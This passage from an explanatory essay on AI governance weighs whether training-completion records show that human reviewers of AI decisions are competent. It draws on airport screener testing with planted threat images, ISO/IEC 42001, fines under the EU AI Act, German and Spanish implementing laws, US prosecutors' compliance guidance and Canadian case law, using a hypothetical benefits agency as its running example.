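The number is so much higher than 33 partly because the agency's test compares a caseworker with a standard, while reliability is how well scores separate screeners from one another. Most screeners were good at finding the projected threats and became more alike over time, so it took more pictures to tell them apart.

The scores also predicted how well screeners found real items. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 tests in which the airport sent people through security with hidden weapons and other prohibited items. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found projected threats more often than real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that they catch 90% of weapons. Earlier research had found that about a third of projected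 images looked unrealistic. The agency would face the same problem if caseworkers learned to recognise old claims.

Regulators of airline pilots and nuclear operators rely more on simulators. Airline pilots in the EU generally have to pass a proficiency check every six months, in which an examiner watches them deal with emergencies such as an engine failure. In the United States, licensed reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle of up to two years. These checks assess competence much more realistically than a quiz does, but people know when they are being tested, so a pass shows what they can do at their best rather than how attentive they are on an ordinary shift.

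Regulators also require demonstrated skill in less dramatic jobs. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Personnel requirements*, nobody may operate or maintain analytical X-ray equipment without both instruction and "demonstrated competence" in matters such as radiation hazards and operating procedures. Instruction and competence are separate conditions, much as they are in Article 26.

None of these jobs is quite like reviewing an AI system's decisions, because they can be tested against clear right answers. An examiner knows what a pilot should do when an engine fails, and a bag either contains a gun or does not. Reviewing fraud flags is similar enough for the comparison to work, but reviewing decisions without a clear right answer, such as shortlists of job candidates, is not.

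### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard from 2023 for how organisations manage their AI systems. Velasco and colleagues expect the staff competence records kept under it to supply the evidence for their tiers. Like other ISO management standards, it requires an organisation to decide what competence people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep documents as evidence. If the organisation tries to fill a gap, for example with a course, it also has to evaluate whether that was effective.

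The last requirement demands more than a completion record, and more than Article 4 does. If the agency sent its caseworkers on a course because they could not recognise wrong flags, it would have to check whether the course had helped. But the standard prescribes no method or pass mark. The agency could test the caseworkers with planted errors, or a supervisor could write that they seemed more confident. The standard also lets an organisation base competence on education or experience, so an auditor might accept a degree certificate and a CV as evidence for a reviewer who had never taken a test. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore suggests that an employer has a process for judging competence, but an outsider cannot learn from it how many errors the employer's reviewers catch.

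### Surveillance, planted cases and small teams

Planting errors is a way to monitor people at work, and caseworkers could reasonably resent it. A caseworker who knows that any file might be a test could become more careful, but she could also become anxious or start looking for signs of a test instead of an error. In Germany, a works council would have a say in a technical system that monitors employees' performance. Keeping the whole programme secret seems unnecessary, since Buser and colleagues' screeners knew that the system was measuring them and their scores still predicted whether they would find real weapons.

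How managers use the results matters more. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the system Buser and colleagues studied could not measure false alarms. If the benefits agency paid a bonus for the catch rate alone, caseworkers could earn it by overturning every decision. It would be fairer to count both missed errors and false alarms, give individual results to the caseworker as feedback, and report only group figures to senior management. But an agency that must show that each reviewer is competent has to keep some individual results on file.

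The tests could also harm claimants. If the software failed to intercept a decision, a claimant whom investigators had already cleared could lose a payment a second time. A careful caseworker might phone a claimant about an old case before deciding it. The files contain sensitive personal data, so the agency would need a legal basis for reusing them and would have to disguise them well. Real claimants would also wait longer while caseworkers handled planted files. A separate practice queue would avoid most of these risks, but caseworkers would know they were being tested.

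Measuring competence is hardest for small employers. A lender with three loan officers would need 99 planted errors, 33 for each, to judge them individually by the agency's standard. It could judge the three together with 33 in total, but an average can hide one officer who misses nearly everything. The lender may also have too few old cases with a known outcome, and all three officers would recognise the ones it has.

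Shared test cases could help. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* provides fictional threat images for British aviation screening equipment. A regulator, or the company that sells the credit model, could maintain a similar set of loan applications and regularly replace the familiar ones. The lender's officers could work through 30 or 40 of them once a year under normal time pressure. They would know it was a test, but the lender would learn much more from it than from a questionnaire about their AI literacy.

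## What a training record protects a deployer from

Complete training records protect the benefits agency against the accusation that it trained nobody, but much less against the accusation that its caseworkers approved suspensions they should have stopped. Suppose an honest claimant loses her payment for six weeks because a caseworker approved a wrong flag without opening the file. The agency can show that the caseworker finished the 90-minute course in March. That might satisfy a regulator under Article 4 of the AI Act, but it probably would not satisfy a judge, and an American prosecutor would ask what the course had achieved.

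### Who supervises Article 4, and whether a breach costs anything

National authorities have supervised Article 4 since August 2026. The Commission's answers on AI literacy assign this task to them rather than to the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body for AI. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This presumably includes ChatGPT, but it is less clear what it means for an employer whose staff use such a system. National authorities still supervise a fraud-detection model from an ordinary software company.

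The EU AI Act sets no fine of its own for breaching the literacy duty in Article 4, but member states may. In the Act's *Chapter XII Penalties*, Article 99 sets maximum fines for a list of breaches that does not include Article 4. Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, and the 2026 amendment, which softened the literacy duty, made explicit that these may include administrative fines. Cabral is therefore right that authorities could not fine anyone for breaching Article 4 on the basis of the AI Act alone, and National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025) correctly reports that penalties depend on national law.

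| Breach by a deployer | Maximum fine in Article 99 |
|---|---|
| Taking no measures to support AI literacy (Article 4) | None set |
| Assigning oversight to people without the necessary competence or training (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |

Oddly, this means an employer can be fined under the Act itself for sending the regulator forged completion records, but not for failing to train anyone.

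### What Germany and Spain add

Germany has not added a fine for breaching the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Its implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default supervisor. It also creates national fines of up to €50,000 for other offences, such as failing to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights or to explain a decision to the person affected.

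The German law exempts public bodies from all fines, including those in Article 99. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the benefits agency if it were federal, and an authority chosen under state law would do so if it were state or municipal. A supervisor that found a breach would have to tell the body above the agency and normally let that body comment before taking action. The supervisor could then order the agency to change its practice, and the finding could embarrass the agency.

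A single claimant could start this process. Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*, point out that anyone may complain to a supervisor about a breach of the Act, including Article 4, even if it did not affect them personally. A complaint also makes an inspection more likely. Inspections of training files will probably be rare otherwise, because the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), planned only about 33 specialist posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for all its tasks under the law, and Article 4 applies to nearly every employer in Germany that uses AI.

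In Spain, the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) published the government's bill on 12 June. The bill would make AESIA responsible for most systems used in public benefits, and for duties under the Act that the bill assigns to nobody else, which would include AI literacy. It also sets penalties, according to Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026). The bill was with a committee in August, according to the parliamentary dossier *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

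No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under Article 4 by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and regulators have little reason to start with a soft duty that carries no EU fine. The Commission suggested in a February 2025 webinar that authorities would probably consider AI literacy after a deployer had breached some other obligation. If so, training records will mostly come up in cases about those other breaches.

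### Fines for assigning the wrong reviewers

The financial risk grows once Article 26 applies to deployers, in December 2027 at the earliest. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures in Article 99, so a bank with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower figure, so a lender with three loan officers and a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

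Completion records could reduce a fine, even though they would not prove that the loan officers had the competence that Article 26 requires. Under Article 99(7), authorities consider the organisational measures a company took and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A lender that organised a serious course would look better than one that did nothing.

A training record can also count against the deployer. If a lender's training slides warn that reviewers under time pressure approve too much, but the lender gives its loan officers three minutes per application, the slides would be good evidence that management knew about the problem.

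Managers can also be personally liable under German law. Ruttloff and colleagues think that inadequate training could count as a failure of supervision under its law on administrative offences if it led to a breach of another duty. The failure is an offence only if proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder.

### What a claimant has to prove

The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it results in harm. But besides the breach, a claimant must generally show that the duty existed to protect people like her, that the law compensates her kind of loss, and that the breach caused that loss.

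German law makes this difficult for someone who sues a private company. The general rule on negligence protects health, property and similar rights but normally doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone whose bank wrongly refused them a loan. A second rule does cover financial loss if the company broke a law meant to protect the claimant. Ruttloff and colleagues, writing in March 2026 about the earlier, stricter text, say that some commentators believe Article 4 is such a law, but that courts have yet to settle this or whether the article protects outsiders at all. The current article expressly does not guarantee any individual's level of literacy, which probably weakens the claimant's argument.

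The benefits agency would face a different kind of claim, because in Germany the state is liable for its officials' mistakes. A court would compare the caseworker with a conscientious official in the same post. If that official would have opened the file, the caseworker was negligent, regardless of what the agency's training software had recorded.

Causation is the hardest part of a claim about training. In City of Canton v. Harris (1989), a woman had fallen ill in police custody and nobody had called for medical help. She argued that the city should have trained its shift commanders to recognise when a prisoner needed a doctor. The US Supreme Court accepted that a city can be liable for failing to train its staff, but only if the failure shows deliberate indifference to people's rights and caused the injury. An officer can do a job badly for reasons unrelated to training, so a court has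 to ask whether a better-trained officer would have prevented the harm.

Most of the agency's claimants could not show this. In the invented trial described earlier, a second course spared only ten of the 160 claimants wrongly suspended each week, or about 6%. A court that asks what would probably have happened would reject a claim that rested on this figure alone. Doubling the time per file and dropping the signature rule spared 80 of the 160, exactly half, which is still not "more likely than not". A claimant would do better to rely on evidence in her own file, such as a bank statement that plainly cleared her.

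If most courses change reviewers' behaviour as little as the experiments suggest, the lack of a course will seldom have caused the harm, so employers that provide no training are also protected.

### Whether complete records rebut negligence

Some defences depend on training records. Under German law, a private employer whose employee unlawfully harms someone can escape liability for that employee by proving that it selected and supervised her with due care. A training record helps, but an employer that never looked at the reviewer's decisions would struggle to show that it had supervised her.

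Data protection law gives deployers less protection. Someone who claims compensation under the GDPR must prove a breach, damage and a causal link, but the organisation must then prove that it was not responsible. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered this defence in a case against juris, a German legal information company that kept sending advertising to a lawyer after he had objected. The Court held that juris could not escape liability just by blaming a person working under its authority who had not followed instructions. The benefits agency would probably not escape liability either by proving that it had taught its caseworker to open every file and blaming her for not doing so.

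Courts have seldom ruled on how well an organisation prepared the people who review its algorithms. A 2023 decision by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came close to the question, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. The court regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Training records would have supplied some of that information, but they would not have shown that anyone had seriously considered the drivers' side.

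A British employment case deals more directly with the value of old training. Under the Equality Act, an employer is liable when one employee harasses another at work, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. In Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen (2021), the employer could show that it had trained the harasser and his managers more than a year earlier, but they behaved as though they had forgotten it. The tribunal called the training "stale" and rejected the defence. The appeal tribunal agreed, and added that brief and superficial training was unlikely to have much effect. The employer had the burden of proof, unlike in an ordinary negligence claim. Still, the case shows that judges can consider how good the training was and whether staff remembered it, as well as when it took place.

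Complete records therefore let the agency rebut the claim that nobody told the caseworkers about wrong flags, but not the claims that it gave them too little time or should have noticed how many wrong flags they approved.

### What American prosecutors ask about training

The US Department of Justice gives credit for results more explicitly than any of the training rules. Prosecutors use its guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (last major update September 2024), to decide whether to charge a company with a crime such as bribery or fraud, what penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor.

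One question in the guidance's section on training is "How has the company measured the effectiveness of the training?" Prosecutors also ask whether the company tested its employees, what it did about those who failed, and whether it looked at how the training affected employees' behaviour or the company's operations. In 2024, the department added questions about AI, including how a company trains employees to use it, what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with, and how the company monitors and enforces accountability.

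If the benefits agency were a company under investigation, it could answer almost none of these questions with its 40 completion records. It could use its test scores to answer the question about testing, and the 22% catch rate from its planted errors to answer the one about behaviour. That catch rate would be embarrassing unless the agency had changed something afterwards.

The comparison is limited because the guidance does not require companies to measure anything, and prosecutors do not apply it as a formula. It also concerns crimes, and a caseworker who approves a wrong flag usually has not committed one. The guidance would be more relevant to a private contractor that charged the government for human reviews nobody had really carried out.

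Training records can also help persuade prosecutors not to charge a company. In 2012, the US Department of Justice prosecuted Garth Peterson, a former Morgan Stanley executive in China who had evaded the bank's internal controls, but did not charge the bank. The department noted that Morgan Stanley had trained him on anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to comply with it at least 35 times. The bank did not have to show that the training worked, and it plainly had not worked on Peterson. But the department also gave the bank credit for monitoring transactions and auditing employees at random, so the records were only part of its defence.

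Under the guidance, a good programme can still fail to stop an offence. A company therefore does not need a perfect result, but it must find out how well its programme works and respond to what it learns. This duty is still closer to an obligation of means than to one of result, even though it includes measurement.

### Consequences for Canadian departments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making carries no fines. Under federal financial administration law, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with measures ranging from additional reporting and training to restrictions on a department's spending authority, and individual officials can face discipline. A department that failed to train its staff might therefore receive only an instruction to train them. A complete training record would protect it from that, at least under the 2023 edition of the directive, which required no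 more than that staff complete the training.

A person who loses a benefit can ask a court to review the decision, but the training file is unlikely to matter much there either. In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), a man challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because immigration officers had used a software tool called Chinook. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the outcome depended on whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. On this approach, the officer's training does not determine whether the decision stands.

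Canadian courts can be stricter when a statute requires an agency to take care. Ewert v. Canada (2018) concerned psychological tests that the prison service used to assess Indigenous prisoners' risk. A statute required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Supreme Court held that the service had broken the law because it had known for years of doubts about whether the tests worked for Indigenous people and had not checked. This was an obligation of means, but the service could not meet it without evidence of how well its tests worked. The case concerned tests rather than reviewers, and the directive is not a statute. But a department with a similar statutory duty would be unwise to ignore signs that its reviewers miss most errors.

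### Cheap courses and blame for the trained reviewer

Critics can argue that completion records reward buying the wrong training. Suppose the benefits agency can train 40 staff with either a video for €20 each or a day of practice on old claims for €300 each. The video would cost €800 in total and the practice day €12,000, but the agency's learning software would export the same 40 rows for either. If a regulator wants only those rows, a manager who buys the practice day has to justify spending an extra €11,200 that made no difference to compliance.

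An agency can also use training records to shift blame to the reviewer. Once it has proof that it taught a caseworker to check every file, it can present her mistake as a personal failure, even if the weekly target left her no time to check. This was fair in Peterson's case, because he knowingly broke the law, but it would be unfair to a caseworker whose workload left her no choice. The juris ruling prevents the agency from using this excuse against a claimant, but it does not protect the caseworker from her employer. In Germany, the state can recover compensation from an official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and a record that she had been told exactly what to check would make gross negligence easier to argue.

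Relying on training records can also discourage deployers from testing their oversight. An agency that plants errors and finds that its staff catch 22% of them has written evidence that its oversight fails, which a claimant's lawyer could use, while an agency that keeps only completion records can say it didn't know of any failure. The American guidance partly corrects this by giving credit for measurement, but a company that measures a problem and does nothing about it is still worse off than before it measured.

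Training records let an inspector spot neglect in a few minutes, for example that 12 of 40 caseworkers never took the course, or that its slides include an instruction not to overturn flags. With 33 specialists for all of Germany's employers, the Bundesnetzagentur could read many files but could not run trials of human oversight in many offices.

The second reply is that small organisations need to know when they have done enough. A lender with three loan officers can keep a list of courses, but it cannot predict what share of the system's errors a judge five years from now would expect those officers to catch. The European Union softened Article 4 partly because of the burden on small organisations.

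These replies justify requiring records, and for most uses of AI they probably justify requiring nothing more. They are weaker reasons for letting records settle a case about a high-risk system. A regulator could give the lender its certainty by accepting a completion record as proof of training, and good results on the shared test applications suggested earlier as proof of competence. The regulator could also remove the advantage of not knowing by promising lower fines to deployers that measure their reviewers' errors and act on the results. The agency would then have reason to respond to its 22% figure by giving caseworkers more time, and a record of that change would help its defence more than another 40 certificates would.
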